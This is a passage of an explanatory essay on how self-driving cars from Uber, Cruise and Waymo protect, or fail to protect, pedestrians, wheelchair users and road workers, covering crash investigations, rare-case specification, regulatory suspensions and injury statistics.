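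Uber told the investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Such braking is a danger to the person inside and to drivers behind. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which Uber's cars were driving themselves, 25 involved another vehicle hitting them from behind. Delaying the braking therefore reduced the risk to people in and behind the car but increased the risk to anyone in front. If the car had been empty, there would have been no occupant to protect, but the risk to drivers behind would still have been a reason for the delay.

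After that second, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. In the parcel company's terms, the objective placed no value on making a collision less severe. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had acted at once, it would have struck her at under 20 miles an hour.

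The Volvo that Uber converted came with automatic braking that could recognise pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. The airbags and seat-belt tighteners, which protect only the people inside, stayed on. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real figures would probably have been worse.

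I would be wrong to read that as a decision to value the employee above pedestrians, as the reason was technical.

But the crash does show how little the pedestrian gained from having an Uber employee in the car. The employee was unhurt, but the measures that kept her safe did nothing for the pedestrian. The employee's job was to be the backup for everyone else, and Uber had cut the crew doing that job from two to one.

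After the crash, Uber changed the software's specification so that it kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and could brake hard to soften a collision. The city replaced the brick pattern with rocks that are difficult to walk on, to try to keep people out.

### Pulling over with somebody underneath

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

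Pulling over after a collision is normally a good default because it gets passengers and other drivers out of the traffic. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had not detected that the woman was under the car. A human driver would almost certainly have got out to look, or at least heard people shouting.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay still after such a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The law is supposed to put this kind of pressure on companies to protect people outside their vehicles. The pressure on Cruise was severe, but it came after the injury.

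### How rare cases reach the specification

It is rare for one car to throw a woman under another, but a fleet will often meet a rare event of some kind. If there were 1,000 unusual situations and each occurred once in 10 million miles, a fleet would meet one every 10,000 miles on average. After 10 million miles, it would still not have met about 370 of them. Finding the rest by driving further would be slow, and someone could be hurt each time the fleet met a new one.

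Companies do encounter some unusual events by driving. In Mountain View, one of Google's early self-driving cars stopped for a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom. Uber's onboard employees could tap a screen to mark events of interest, and the NTSB gives a stopped school bus as an example. When nobody is aboard, the company has to find such events in its recordings or hear about them from other people.

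Training on more data about a group of people doesn't always make automated vehicles safer for everyone in it. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, tested how automated-vehicle software would respond to a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In simulation, the vehicles ran the friend over. After the developers trained the software on more images of wheelchair users, it ran her over with greater confidence, because it had learned more about how people usually move in wheelchairs.

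Complaints can reveal problems that don't appear in the fleet's own data. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the ramp she needed to get off the road while the traffic lights were changing. Her university paused the robots until the company had reviewed the incident. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 incidents of driverless cars getting in its way.

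Such complaints matter because the incidents behind them seldom appear in crash statistics. In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Hawkins describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The car hit nobody, so the incident would not normally count in the crash data that companies must report. Unions for fire and road crews have a similar worry. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, told senators in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that these workers depend on vehicles behaving predictably.

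A complaint has more effect when it comes from an organisation with evidence. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars driving past while children were getting on or off. The school district reported at least 19 cases in 2025, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Like the hedgehogs in the gardens, the children had always been there, but they had a school district to complain on their behalf. Adding the situation to the specification still did not ensure that the cars handled it. Hawkins reports more cases after the recall, and Shepardson (2026) describes investigations by both federal safety agencies.

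Engineers can also try to think of the cases beforehand. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, contains long lists of things that designers might forget, including unusual road users. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting, describes them as "did you think of that?" lists. A company that follows the standard must deal with each relevant item or explain why it need not, and an independent assessor checks the argument. Checking the lists would be an easy way for designers to notice that they had left out jaywalkers. But American law does not require companies to use the standard, and a list covers only what its writers have thought of or learned from earlier accidents.

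### Waymo's freeway suspension

California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) also reports a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Despite that headline, the order covered only California. Waymo itself extended the pause to its other freeway markets, and Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five in all.

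The department called the intrusions an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrections made after similar incidents in May. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second freeway halt of the year. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

Passengers and road workers share the risk when a car enters a work zone at speed, because the car may hit a worker or hit a parked lorry and kill its own passengers. Waymo therefore had a strong reason to keep its customers out of work zones, but its cars still went in. The need to protect people aboard can motivate designers to handle a rare case without showing them how to do it. The regulator resorted to the warehouse's remedy of separating machines from workers, and kept the cars away until Waymo could show that it had fixed the problem.

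### What the crash figures show

Despite those failures, the record on ordinary streets is very good. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it cannot show whether road workers there are safe.

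Independent researchers reach similar results on less data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The institute had to judge which of the companies' many minor incidents belonged in the second group, and it warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a much larger fleet.

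Part of Waymo's safety advantage comes from carrying fewer people rather than from how its cars drive. A robotaxi has no driver to injure, and it often travels empty between customers. According to Hawkins, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety found that 45 per cent of the crashes Waymo reported involved no passengers. Waymo accepts that empty cars explain some of the fall in injuries but doubts that they explain most of it, because airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and crashes that set them off also fell, by 82 per cent.

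The injury figures for people outside the car are more useful here, because having fewer people aboard cannot lower them. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. Although Waymo's software still makes mistakes around school buses and work zones, these figures are strong evidence against the idea that a company with paying passengers will neglect everybody else.

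Empty trips add miles that a private driver might not have driven. But at Waymo's injury crash rate, its cars would have to travel more than five times as far as the drivers they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose.

None of this shows whether Waymo's cars treat people outside the car differently when they carry no passengers. The same software drives the same streets with and without passengers, which is closer to a proper experiment than anything armies have produced, but seven pedestrian crashes are far too few to compare the two kinds of trip. Researchers could instead compare how much room the cars leave pedestrians, and how hard they brake for them, with and without a passenger. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the company's engineers could collect enough data without waiting for injuries.
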